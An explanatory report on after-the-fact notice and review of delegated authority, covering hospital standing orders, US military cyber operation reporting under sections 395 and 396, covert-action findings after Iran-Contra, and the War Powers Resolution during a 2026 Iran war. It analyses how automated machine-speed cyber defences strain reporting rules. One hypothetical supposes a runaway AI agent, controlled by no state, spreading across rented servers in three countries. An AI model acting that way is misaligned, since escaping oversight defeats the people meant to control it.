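# After-the-fact notification and review of delegated operational authority, and whether they can govern machine-speed action

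## What delegated authority and after-the-fact duties are

Governments regularly let an agency or a military commander take a class of actions, within limits, without asking before each one. This permission tends to come with duties that apply after the action, such as telling a legislative committee what happened, opening the files to an independent auditor, or asking the legislature to renew the permission when it expires. Legal writers call control before an act *ex ante* and control after it *ex post*. Lawmakers designed most after-the-fact controls for people, who act at a pace that other people can follow. Software now does some of the same work, such as cyber defence, and it can act too fast for anyone to consider each step.

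### Permission in advance

*Standing authority* is permission given in advance to take a class of actions without asking for approval each time. Those with the right to decide grant it when they are too slow or too far away to decide themselves.

Hospital staff act first and get a doctor's signature afterwards every day. When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a nurse can give aspirin under a standing order, a written protocol that the hospital's doctors approved beforehand, even if the responsible doctor has not yet seen the patient. In early 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that sets conditions for hospitals in the Medicare insurance programme, seemed to rule this out. A note in its guidance required an order from the responsible practitioner before staff could start such a protocol. CMS withdrew the note in October. Its *Standing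 Orders in Hospitals* (2008) explains that the note might confuse rapid response teams about whether they could begin treatment in an emergency. Staff could treat first and enter the order in the record as soon as possible afterwards, for the physician to sign. In *CMS memo OKs use of standing orders*, Barbara Tomar of the American College of Emergency Physicians says the argument had been about when, not whether, the physician must document the order.

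Under *42 CFR 482.24*, a hospital may use standing orders only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders approve them and review them regularly, and the hospital shows that they fit recognised, evidence-based guidelines. The orders must also be dated, timed and signed promptly in the patient's record. CMS said in 2008 that a doctor cannot authenticate an entry the doctor has no means of reading, and that letting a deadline for objections pass does not count as signing. Legislatures do not generally hold themselves to that standard. An agency that sends a committee a notice has met its duty even if the committee files it unread.

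To follow a military example, the reader needs to know some American institutions. Congress, the US legislature, consists of the Senate and the House of Representatives. It does most of its detailed supervision through committees. The *congressional defense committees* are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, four in all. The Department of Defense runs the armed forces under a civilian Secretary of Defense. Cyber Command conducts the department's operations in computer networks.

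In 2018 Congress gave the President and the Secretary of Defense advance permission for a class of cyber operations. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) sets out the terms. The two officials must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the United States in cyberspace. They may then authorise the Secretary to respond through the head of Cyber Command. The response must be "appropriate and proportional", take place in foreign networks, and aim to stop the attacks or discourage new ones. Congress thus limited the adversary, the place and the scale of the response, but it does not vote on individual operations. The defense committees receive a report within 48 hours of an operation and a quarterly account of these actions, and a wider group of committees receives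 a yearly report on the attacks against the United States.

### Three duties that follow the act

*After-the-fact notification* is a duty to tell an overseer about an action after it happens, usually within a fixed time. The head of a department must normally notify one or more committees of the legislature. Deadlines vary. One section of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Defense 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation to report it, while another requires the Secretary to brief the defense committees each quarter on the previous quarter's military activity in cyberspace.

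The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) has a plainer example. A 2018 law let the Secretary of the Navy waive a limit on a ship's deployment overseas, provided the Secretary notified the defense committees in writing of the waiver, the date the deployment should end and the reasons for extending it. Every such duty has a *reporting unit*, meaning whatever counts as one reportable thing. The unit in this law is one waiver for one ship, but under other duties it may be an operation, a strike, a search or a weapon. The choice of unit matters because a notice about an operation need not mention each thing that happened within it.

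A committee that receives a notice can ask questions, call witnesses, draft a new law or try to cut a budget, but the notice itself gives it no right to halt anything. Legislators accept this partly as a compromise. The Congressional Research Service observes that members who disagree over whether to grant a power can agree to grant it with a reporting condition. The Service also found more than 3,000 reporting requirements of all kinds in the laws of a single two-year Congress, and it knew of no complete inventory of the reports agencies owed or of those they had sent. It can therefore be hard to establish even whether a required report arrived on time.

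*Review* is the examination of past actions by someone who did not take them, whether or not that person can order a change. In US departments the permanent reviewer is the *inspector general*, an official inside the department who audits and investigates it and reports both to its head and to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 70 such offices existed in July 2026. Most can demand agency records, issue subpoenas and hire their own staff. The agency head cannot forbid an audit or investigation except, in some cases, for national security reasons, which is a large exception for military and intelligence work.

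No general deadline sets how soon a review must follow the action it examines. An inspector general may start a review because a statute requires it, because Congress asks, or on the office's own initiative. Regular reports go to the head of the agency twice a year, by the end of April and October, and the agency head has 30 days to send them to Congress. But the inspector general reports "particularly serious or flagrant problems" to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send that report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. Investigations of individuals can end in prosecution or dismissal. When a review covers a programme or rule, the inspector general makes recommendations and the agency decides whether to follow them. Recommendations it has not carried out continue to appear in the half-yearly reports.

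All this depends on the reviewer's independence, which has weakened. Early in Donald Trump's second term, the President removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court agreed that the removals were improper but declined to order reinstatement at that early stage of the case, because the President could give the notice and remove the same people again. This is an awkward precedent for notice duties in general, since the President's breach of one did not undo the removals. An early count by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, found that some inspectors general issued far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year.

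A *sunset clause* ends a legal authority on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Officials don't have to file anything under the clause, but whoever wants the power to continue must ask the legislature, which can refuse, renew the power or attach new conditions. France applies a similar device to military action abroad. As Deeks describes it, the government must notify the National Assembly within three days of intervening. The Assembly may debate the intervention but does not vote on it. If the operation lasts more than four months, the government must ask the Assembly to authorise the extension.

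Congress can postpone expiry dates by years. It set up a committee of inspectors general to oversee COVID-19 relief spending until 2025, then extended the committee to 2034 in a budget law that also widened its remit. That expiry date applied to an overseer rather than an operational power, but Congress can renew either one by including the renewal in a much larger bill, where few members will base their vote on the renewal alone.

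### How prior approval differs

*Prior approval* is a decision that someone outside the operating unit must make before a particular action. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a federal court that sits largely in secret, rules on whether to give this approval when the government asks to conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes. In 2018, by contrast, Congress granted standing authority for a whole class of cyber operations, so nobody has to return to Congress before each one.

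In practice, the difference matters when the overseer objects. In 2013 the British government asked Parliament to approve military action in Syria, and Parliament voted it down. A duty to notify afterwards could not have produced that result. Deeks argues that legislatures have far more leverage when they have a say beforehand, because sending troops "often operates as a one-way ratchet": once soldiers are in the field, a vote to bring them home or stop paying for them can look unpatriotic or weak. The argument is weaker for short operations. Deeks grants that a legislature has more political room to condemn an action that is already over or that involved few troops, as will often be true of cyber operations. But condemning a finished operation carries little political risk because the legislature can no longer prevent it.

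Rules that require prior approval also make exceptions when time is short. Most constitutions that require a legislature's consent to the use of force make an exception for sudden attacks. Germany, where parliament and the courts both have strong roles in such decisions, lets the government act alone in "imminent danger" but requires it to seek parliament's approval promptly afterward. This emergency rule resembles the hospital's. Both require more than notification, because the German parliament must approve and the physician must sign.

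Advance notice falls between approval and after-the-fact notification. An agency that must tell a committee before it acts does not need the committee's consent, but the committee has time to object or to pass a law.

### What a duty can achieve

People who defend an after-the-fact duty may have different benefits in mind. The least ambitious is a record, such as the nurse's chart entry, which establishes who gave what and when, even if nobody reads it for a year.

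The same entry may also deter misuse. A nurse who knows that the physician will read and sign the order has a reason to stay within the protocol. It can do so only if the person acting expects someone to read the entry and cares what that reader thinks. The evidence that notifying a legislature has this effect is only suggestive. The Congressional Research Service says only that a duty to keep Congress informed "may provide a disincentive" to actions that could provoke legislation. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave. That conclusion concerns oversight as a whole, so it supports a notice duty only where someone in Congress follows up on the notice.

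Correction means changing the rules for future cases, so it does not repair harm already done. When hospital leaders review and rewrite a standing order, for example, the change does not help a patient whom the old protocol harmed. An inspector general prompts correction by recommending it, and a legislature can require it as a condition of renewing an expiring power.

Stopping is the most demanding of the four. The overseer must learn of the action while some of it is still under way. A physician who reaches the bedside can cancel the remaining doses, but cannot undo the one the patient has already swallowed. The overseer also needs a *power to stop*, the legal ability to halt an operation or suspend the authority for it. A right to be notified does not confer this power. Congress as a whole can end an operation by passing a law or withholding money, but the committee that reads the notice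 cannot do either alone.

*Discipline* here means deterrence, correction or stopping. A record by itself is not discipline, although the other three are hard to achieve without one.

### Action at machine speed

*Machine-speed action* is action that software completes faster than a person can consider each step. It is not new. Deeks cites a 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, on a tool called Tutelage, which inspected three million packets of data per second on an unclassified military network to block attacks. No one could approve those decisions one at a time, and no committee could make use of a separate notice for each. The pressure to automate comes partly from adversaries, because a defender whose opponent attacks at machine speed may have to match that speed to respond at all.

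Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) point out that existing regulations and liability rules assume that a person observes an incident, weighs the options and then authorises a response. The newer cyber defence systems they examine, however, choose among responses and act without real-time human authorisation, within limits that their designers set. They add that most systems in use still work under fixed rules and human oversight.

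Requiring a person to approve each step restores the human decision but loses the speed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, published in May 2026, says such a step could be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage. Leaving control until afterwards keeps the speed, but the software may have finished, or repeated the same action many times under the same permission, before any overseer hears of the first instance. Sources also disagree about how well a later reviewer could see what happened. Deeks suggests that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit than human decision-makers, but a review of Deeks's later work, published in the national security law publication Lawfare, says Congress may not know which incidents to investigate.

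## The 48-hour notice for sensitive US military cyber operations

Congress enacted the 48-hour deadline for reporting sensitive military cyber operations in December 2017, as section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It modelled the requirement on a 2013 duty to report raids and drone strikes outside major war zones. That duty at first required only "prompt" notice, and Congress added a 48-hour limit in 2016, according to *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare*, a 2021 history by Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues that draws on interviews with officials and congressional staff. The cyber requirement had the limit from the start. Congress has since changed the definition of a reportable operation twice and added related reporting requirements.

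### What the Secretary must send

The Secretary of Defense must send the congressional defense committees "notice in writing" of a sensitive military cyber operation promptly, and no later than 48 hours "following such operation". Congress did not list what the notice must contain, and left the details to procedures that the Secretary writes and sends to the committees. The Secretary must give the committees 14 days' notice before changing those procedures, although they get no advance notice of an operation itself.

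If news of an operation leaks, the Secretary must ensure, as far as practicable, that the committees are told of it immediately. A phone call is enough at first, but a written notice must follow within 48 hours of the call. Since 2019, the Secretary or a designee has had to sign that notice.

Section 395 contains no penalty for a late or missing notice. Congress enforced another reporting requirement more strongly in the act that created the section, withholding 40 percent of one defense agency's money for White House communications until the President submitted a report on national cyber policy, according to notes in the U.S. Code. If the Pentagon fails to give notice within 48 hours, the only consequences are those the committees later choose to impose.

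### Which operations are reportable

Whether a cyber operation must be reported depends on who carries it out, its target, and its risk. The US armed forces must carry it out, so an operation by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does not count. It may be offensive or defensive. The intended cyber effect must be against a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including the country's armed forces and any proxy forces it has elsewhere. An operation is exempt if US forces are in hostilities with the target and the government has publicly acknowledged it.

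The operation must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- a medium or high estimate of collateral effects, meaning effects on things other than the target
- a medium or high "intelligence gain or loss", for example the loss of a spying foothold that the target will now find and close
- a medium or high probability of political retaliation
- a medium or high probability of detection, when the operation is meant to stay hidden
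- medium or high collateral effects in the event, whatever the estimate was

The Secretary can also bring an operation under the section by deciding that this is "appropriate", whatever its ratings. On a literal reading, that decision replaces only the risk conditions, so an operation against a target that is neither a country nor a terrorist organization stays outside the section however serious the Secretary thinks it is. The Secretary can still tell the committees about it.

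Congress named a source for only one of the five ratings. The probability of political retaliation comes from the "political military assessment" in the operation's concept of operations, the document that sets out what the planners intend to do. The wording for the other four is "is determined to", without saying by whom, which presumably leaves them to the Pentagon as well. The department that wants to run an operation therefore also produces the ratings that determine whether Congress is told of it within two days.

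Chesney (2019), in *Military Cyber Operations*, quoted by Hathaway and colleagues, saw "some play in the joints" between low and medium risk. A planner who rates a borderline operation low-risk breaks no obvious rule. Because that rating means the committees receive no notice, they have no reason to question it, at least until the next quarterly briefing.

The section has two exceptions. One covers training exercises, if every country where the effects will occur has consented. The other covers covert action, which has its own rules for presidential approval and for reporting to the intelligence committees.

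The covert-action exception could have exempted many cyber operations from the notice requirement, because hidden operations are normal in cyberspace and the CIA had argued that those outside war zones were covert action. In August 2018 Congress classed secret, deniable military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which the covert-action rules do not cover. As a result, oversight of these operations went to the defense committees, and the sensitive ones came under section 395.

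### How the definition changed

The original test, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Matters* (2018), was geographic. An operation was sensitive if the armed forces intended it to have effects outside a place where they were in hostilities or where the United States had declared hostilities. The test had no risk threshold, so every offensive operation that met it was reportable. A defensive operation that met it was reportable only if it also took place outside the Pentagon's networks and aimed to defeat an ongoing or imminent threat. The 2018 amendments gave the section its present number and corrected a cross-reference but did not change the definition.

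In December 2019 Congress narrowed the notice requirement for offensive operations and widened it for defensive ones. New risk conditions excluded offensive operations that were rated low on every risk measure. Congress also deleted the limits on defensive operations, so action inside the Pentagon's own networks could now require notice.

Congress added a risk threshold to the law in response to a complaint from the House Armed Services Committee. Earlier in 2019, the committee had said that the Pentagon's definition and threshold for sensitive operations was "not aligned with the intent of the committee", as Hathaway and colleagues report. The 2017 text had no risk threshold, so the Pentagon was apparently applying its own, which suggests that a clear legal duty may not be enough. The new threshold narrowed the duty on paper, but it may have increased what the Pentagon reported if the Pentagon's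 own threshold was higher. Outsiders cannot check, because they have neither the old threshold nor the notices.

The January 2021 amendment replaced the geographic test for notice with one based on the target's identity. Hathaway and colleagues give the example of Syria, where US forces were already fighting. A cyber operation there against Bashar al-Assad's government needed no notice under the geographic test, but did under the new one because the United States was not in hostilities with that government.

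The same change narrowed the notification duty in other ways. Suppose the United States is openly fighting an armed group that rents a server in a neutral country. An attack on that server would have met the old geographic test because its effects fall outside the war zone. It fails the current test because the target is an acknowledged enemy, though the neutral country's government might reasonably prefer the old one. Operations against criminals are also no longer covered, because criminals are usually neither a country nor a terrorist organization. Chesney, quoted by Hathaway and colleagues, interprets the change as a shift in Congress's concern from diplomatic repercussions to mission creep and escalation.

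Which cyber operations require a 48-hour notice depends partly on the meaning of "hostilities", a word section 395 takes from the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, explains that executive-branch lawyers interpret the word narrowly. In 2011 they concluded that US airstrikes in Libya were not hostilities, because the mission and the means were limited and there was little risk of American casualties or escalation. Such interpretations normally spare the executive branch a report to Congress, but under section 395 they increase the number of cyber operations that require notice, because fewer fights count as hostilities.

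### The other reports

The neighbouring section 396 of the U.S. Code concerns weapons. If a military department has approved a cyber capability for use as a weapon under international law, the Secretary must notify the defense committees within 48 hours of each use. The requirement applies regardless of the target, the risk or whether the country is at war. The exceptions for exercises held with consent and for covert action are the same as in section 395.

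Section 396 does not define "weapon", however, and read literally, its 48-hour rule does not cover a capability that nobody has approved. Each quarter, the committees also receive the combined results of the Pentagon's legal reviews of cyber weapons. Congress decided against requiring a separate report on each review because, according to Hathaway and colleagues, the negotiators thought the number of reports could become burdensome.

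The quarterly briefings under section 484 are older and broader than the 48-hour notice. The requirement began in January 2013 as a single sentence, which the U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* (2013) preserves. The briefings first went only to the two Armed Services committees but now go to all four defense committees. They cover "all offensive and significant defensive" operations of the previous quarter, including clandestine ones, with separate accounts for each command. Since 2021 they must also cover any new presidential directives and delegations of authority, as the current text in the U.S. Code shows. The briefings come with a classified one-page summary, which the law calls a "placemat", and an unclassified memorandum.

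Section 1642 of the fiscal year 2019 defense act, which became law in August 2018, gives advance permission to act against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The Secretary must give notice of operations under it "in accordance with section 395". That phrase could mean that every such operation needs a 48-hour notice, or only those that meet section 395's definition. The second reading fits the words better, since section 395 has no procedure for operations outside its definition. Under that reading, a low-risk operation against Russia could wait for the quarterly report.

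In December 2022, Congress added a similar permission to respond to attacks by any foreign power on the government or critical infrastructure. The provision has no reporting clause, so the general reporting duties apply.

| Source of the duty | What the Pentagon reports | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 395 | A sensitive cyber operation | Within 48 hours after it | Defense committees |
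| Section 396 | Use of an approved cyber weapon | Within 48 hours after it | Defense committees |
| Section 396 | Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons | Quarterly | Defense committees |
| Section 484 | All offensive and significant defensive operations | Quarterly | Defense committees |
| 2019 act, section 1642 | Actions against the four named countries | At least quarterly, in years when there are any | Defense committees |
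| 2020 act, section 1642 | Cyber authority the President delegates, and concepts of operations the Secretary approves under it | Within 15 days | Armed Services committees |
| 2020 act, section 1644 | "Named" operations of the past year | By 1 March | Defense committees |

Congress prescribed contents for several of these reports, but only the yearly report on named operations requires the Secretary to give specified facts about each operation, including the objective, the countries or forces affected, the method, the units involved and the extra cost. But the act does not define "named", and the report may leave out cyber effects operations already notified to Congress. A committee therefore cannot use the report as a complete list for checking its 48-hour notices.

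### The test applied

The results below are readings of the text, not rulings by a court or by the Pentagon.

In the first example, Cyber Command disables a database used by the intelligence service of a state at peace with the United States. The armed forces carry out the operation, the target is a country and there are no hostilities, so whether notice is required depends on the risk ratings. A planner would find it hard to justify a low rating on every risk for an attack on a foreign intelligence service.

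A cyberattack on another state could still fall outside the notice requirement. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Cyber Command attacked Iranian systems. Chesney describes the operation as a de-escalatory response while the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes. A planner could have argued that retaliation was unlikely because the operation was de-escalatory. If the other ratings were also low, today's text would not have required a 48-hour notice unless the Secretary chose to send one or the operation did more damage than expected.

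Suppose the United States is openly at war with a country and attacks its air-defence network with malicious software. Section 395 does not apply, even if the software spreads to hospitals in a neighbouring state. The risk conditions matter only for operations that pass the target test, and this one fails because its intended effect was against an acknowledged enemy. Section 396 still requires notice within 48 hours if the software is an approved cyber weapon. Otherwise the committees would learn of the attack, and perhaps of the spread to hospitals, at the quarterly briefing.

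An operation against a criminal group, such as a gang that runs ransomware for its own profit, also falls outside section 395 unless the group is a foreign terrorist organization or acts as a state's proxy force. In December 2023 Congress authorised the Secretary to conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the border. That provision, recorded in the notes in the U.S. Code, has no separate notice requirement. The weapon notice and the quarterly briefing may still cover such operations.

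The notice requirement probably also doesn't cover operations against an AI agent that no state or terrorist organization controls. Suppose such an agent is running on rented servers in three countries, and Cyber Command shuts the servers down. On the more natural reading of the text, no notice is due, even if all three governments are likely to retaliate. The text covers effects "against a country" and lists a country's armed forces and proxies as examples, which suggests that Congress meant governments and those who fight for them. It would be a stretch to read the phrase as covering any machine on a country's territory. Before 2021, the geographic test would have covered the shutdown. Congress probably did not have runaway software in mind when it removed that test.

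### What counts as one operation

Section 395 works well enough for a single intrusion that a team plans and carries out, but it is harder to apply to an automated defence because it does not define "operation". It defines a sensitive operation as an "action" of a certain kind, then lists the kinds as "an offensive cyber operation" and "a defensive cyber operation".

Suppose instead that the Pentagon installs software that detects intrusions by a foreign state and disables the servers behind them, 4,000 times in an hour. The example uses software that strikes back because software that only drops hostile traffic at the Pentagon's own gateway arguably has no effect "against a country". Such tools are plausible. Deeks describes a 2017 Pentagon contract called Voltron for software that automatically finds, repairs and exploits security flaws, and cites a report that the National Security Agency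 had developed or sought a system to launch counterattacks by itself.

If each disabled server counts as an operation, the Pentagon would have to send up to 4,000 notices for the first hour. Each notice would have its own deadline and depend on risk ratings that nobody had time to make. The first would be due two days after the first action, and by then the software would have acted 192,000 times if it continued at the same rate.

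If the whole deployment is one operation, a single notice is enough. The text supports this reading better, because it refers to "the associated concept of operations", and people write a plan for a system, not for each response the system makes. But the deadline runs from the end of the operation, so a defence that stays on for a year might not produce a notice until somebody turns it off. Congress also did not prescribe the contents, so the notice need not state how many times the software acted or against whom.

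The Pentagon could also choose something in between, such as one notice per day or per wave of attacks. That would be sensible, though it would also mean that the Pentagon decides how much one notice covers, in procedures that the committees see but do not approve.

An operation estimated to have low collateral effects also becomes reportable if its actual effects are medium or high. With automated action, someone has to examine the results to find this out, but the 48 hours run from the operation, not from the discovery. If analysts find in the second week that the software disabled a hospital's server, the notice is already late.

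Section 396 has the same difficulty because it covers each "use" of a capability, and software can use a capability thousands of times. Combined reporting, which Congress has already accepted for legal reviews, is the obvious solution, but a total would not show the one strike that went wrong unless the report also had to list exceptions.

The 15-day notice in the 2020 act copes better with speed because it covers the authority itself. The Secretary must report a new delegation from the President and then each concept of operations approved under it, including the planned activities, objectives, countries and relevant orders. One automated system would produce one such notice, which could reach the Armed Services committees while the system was still running or even before anyone switched it on. The committees could then object while changes were still possible, but they would not learn from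 the notice what the software went on to do.

### What is known about compliance

Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from complaints, because the notices go to committees that must protect classified information. The earliest complaint, from early 2011, predates section 395. According to a news story cited by Hathaway and colleagues, the Senate Armed Services Committee was concerned that the Pentagon had left cyber activities out of its quarterly report on clandestine military operations. Congress responded with the quarterly cyber briefings, which became law about two years later. In 2020 the same committee was again insisting that the briefings cover "all" offensive operations, including activity that stops short of producing effects.

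This last point matters because much cyber work consists of getting into a network and waiting. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that section 395 does not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a physical attack. Planners can still make that argument under the present wording by saying that an intrusion meant only to secure access is not yet intended to achieve an effect. The committees may then hear about the access in a quarterly briefing, and get a 48-hour notice only if someone uses it.

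The longest public dispute was over National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified directive that President Trump issued in 2018 to streamline approval for cyber missions. It replaced the process under President Obama, which required several agencies to review and approve an offensive cyber operation. Cyber Command used its new authorities on election day that November to cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 election. The White House would not show the directive to any member of Congress.

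Members of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee wrote to the President in February 2019 to object. In July, Representative Jim Langevin accused the White House of stonewalling and proposed an amendment that would have forced disclosure. The amendment failed, and that December Congress instead passed the 15-day notice requirement for delegations. The White House shared the directive in March 2020, about a year and a half after it took effect, but only members with the necessary clearance could read it.

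During that time the committees had a right to be notified of each sensitive operation within 48 hours, but they could not read the rules under which officials approved them. Members could therefore learn what Cyber Command had done but could not judge whether it had stayed within its permission. The episode changed the law. Whether pressure from Congress also brought about the disclosure is less clear, because Hathaway and colleagues do not report why the White House relented.

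Even a notice that arrives on time may not reach the members who need it. After an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in January 2020, the Senate Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees debated how to respond but lacked crucial information about US cyber operations against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, who sat on both committees, had learned relevant facts in classified Armed Services briefings but could not disclose them to the Foreign Relations Committee, which has jurisdiction over war powers. Section 395 notices have the same problem because they go only to the defense committees.

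The defense committees have also wanted more cyber operations. One staff member told Hathaway and colleagues that the committees at first feared Cyber Command would behave like a "bull in a china shop". It proved cautious, and by 2018 Congress was pressing it to act. Another staff member recalled that Congress had been among the most active in pushing the Pentagon towards a more offensive approach. Some reports indicate that the number of operations then rose sharply. Committees that asked for more operations can still object to a reckless one, but they are less likely to treat a notice as a reason to slow down.

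Writing in July 2020, Chesney thought that such rules make officials more careful, because they know someone outside their immediate circle will hear what they did. In extreme cases, Chesney thought, the rules might also let outsiders stop an undesirable activity. Chesney was describing how the rules should work, and added that finding out how well they did work would take extensive interviews with the people who applied them.

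Hathaway and colleagues did some of that interviewing for their history. They judged that only a few modest gaps remained in Congress's power to oversee military cyber operations, assuming the executive branch complies with its reporting duties. Their account of the cyber reporting duties traces several changes to the law but gives no case in which a 48-hour notice led Cyber Command to alter or halt an operation.

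## Notifying Congress of hostilities and covert action, from Iran-Contra to the 2026 Iran war

Two older laws cover most of what the 48-hour cyber notice leaves out, namely covert action and operations against an enemy that US forces are openly fighting. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report hostilities to Congress within 48 hours, and to end them after 60 days if Congress has not authorised them. The covert-action law requires late notice to be given "in a timely fashion" but sets no fixed deadline. Each law has had its hardest test over Iran. In 1986 the President withheld notice of a covert operation for more than nine months, until a magazine exposed it. In 2026 the President reported a war within 48 hours, but the war was still going on nine months later.

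### What each law requires

A covert action is an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's part in it. Before one starts, the President must approve a *finding*, a formal decision that the operation supports a foreign-policy aim and is important to national security. The ordinary rule is stricter than the one for war, because the President is supposed to tell the intelligence committees of both chambers about the finding before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the President may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. If the President tells nobody in advance, the President must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why they had no prior notice, but Congress has never specified how long the delay may be.

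The War Powers Resolution sets firmer deadlines. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains how its two main provisions fit together. Section 4(a)(1) gives the President 48 hours to report that US forces have entered hostilities, or a situation where "imminent involvement in hostilities" is clear. Section 5(b) requires the President to "terminate any use" of those forces within 60 days unless Congress has authorised it. The 60 days run from the date the report was submitted or due, whichever is earlier, so reporting late doesn't extend the deadline. The President can claim up to 30 more days if needed to withdraw the troops safely. The limit works much like a sunset clause, since the operation must end if Congress does nothing.

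Section 5(c) also let a majority of both chambers order the troops home at any time by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use legislative vetoes like this one. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which are binding but which the President can veto. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), by the former government lawyers Bridgeman and Finucane, calls the result an inversion of the Constitution. A President needs a majority in Congress to start a war lawfully, yet opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to stop one that a President started alone.

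### The finding that Congress did not see

In 1985 President Reagan's staff began a secret effort to supply missiles to Iran, partly to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The government was publicly urging other countries not to arm Iran at the time. Israel sent the first missiles from its own stocks, and in November 1985 the CIA helped move a shipment of anti-aircraft missiles without a presidential finding. The agency's lawyers drafted one afterwards, and Reagan signed it in December. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, destroyed it in November 1986, as the affair was becoming public.

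On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a new finding that authorized direct American arms sales to Iran. In it he instructed the head of the CIA not to report it to Congress "until I otherwise direct", and he had not directed otherwise before the story broke. The United States sold Iran 1,000 anti-tank missiles in February, then more missiles and spare parts. The secretaries of state and defense had both argued against the policy, so a congressional committee that heard of it in January would have had powerful allies inside the government.

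On 3 November, 290 days after Reagan signed the finding, the Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* reported that American officials had made a secret trip to Tehran. On 19 November Reagan announced that the United States would sell no more arms to Iran. Six days later the Attorney General disclosed that White House staff had diverted some of the proceeds to the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred US intelligence agencies from supporting.

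Publicity thus stopped the sales in little more than two weeks, because they depended on secrecy and were politically impossible to continue once exposed. A notice to the committees would not have been public or given anyone the power to stop the sales, but it could have started the same argument before the first 1,000 missiles left. Notice is probably most effective against operations that depend on secrecy, but the law lets a President delay notice of those operations.

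### How long "timely" can be

On 17 December 1986 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, issued an opinion defending the delay. OLC argued that the President's constitutional responsibility for foreign relations included secret negotiations. Congress had vaguely required "timely" notice instead of setting a deadline, and in the same statute had limited the duty to inform to what was consistent with the President's constitutional powers. OLC therefore concluded that the President had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress and could wait until disclosure would no longer endanger the operation.

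That reasoning treated months of meetings and shipments as one reporting unit, an initiative still in progress, so the notice was not yet late. The same argument could justify delaying notice indefinitely, because an operation that keeps failing is never finished and may need secrecy for years.

The case for some delay is stronger than the Iran sales suggest. In 1980 President Carter's administration did not tell the committees in advance about the operation that smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran with Canadian help. A leak could have gotten the diplomats killed. But the rescue lasted only weeks and had an obvious end, after which the government could tell Congress everything.

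The congressional committees that investigated the affair recommended in 1987 that the president notify Congress before a covert action or, in rare cases, within 48 hours of the finding. The Senate passed a bill with that limit in 1988, but it did not become law. President George H. W. Bush wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1989 that any delay would normally last no more than "a few days", but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. Bush vetoed one version of the reform in 1990 and signed another in August 1991. Most of it is now in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

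The 1991 law dealt well with the paperwork abuses. A finding must be in writing. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the President's decision when it is made and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, which rules out a repeat of December 1985. It must list the agencies involved and whether outsiders will take part, and it cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. Government departments may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

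Congress kept the phrase "in a timely fashion." The lawmakers who negotiated the final text recorded their understanding that it meant a few days, but that limit appears in a President's letter and a committee's explanation, not in the law. The ban on spending also depends on the finding, so a President who signs one and tells nobody may still spend. If a President today signed the January 1986 finding, put it in a safe and relied on the OLC's reading, the statute would set no date after which the committees could object that notice was late, even if they knew about the finding.

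### Sixty days in 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported this to Congress on 2 March, within the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour deadline. The date of that report made 1 May the last day for hostilities without congressional authorisation. On 7 April Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The US Navy began a blockade of Iranian oil exports on 13 April. On 19 April US forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and Marines then boarded and seized it.

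On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire with Iran since 7 April, and that the hostilities which began on 28 February "have terminated". He therefore treated the 60-day requirement as met. In the letter he also conceded that hostilities had begun, which presidents usually avoid doing. Earlier presidents often left unclear which part of the law they were reporting under, so that they could later deny that any 60-day clock had started.

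The administration had not published its full legal reasoning when critics responded in May and June, but the outline is clear enough. It starts from a definition the State Department gave Congress in 1975, under which hostilities are situations where US units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. Under this reasoning, a ceasefire that holds ends hostilities, and if shooting starts again, the President sends a new report and has another 60 days.

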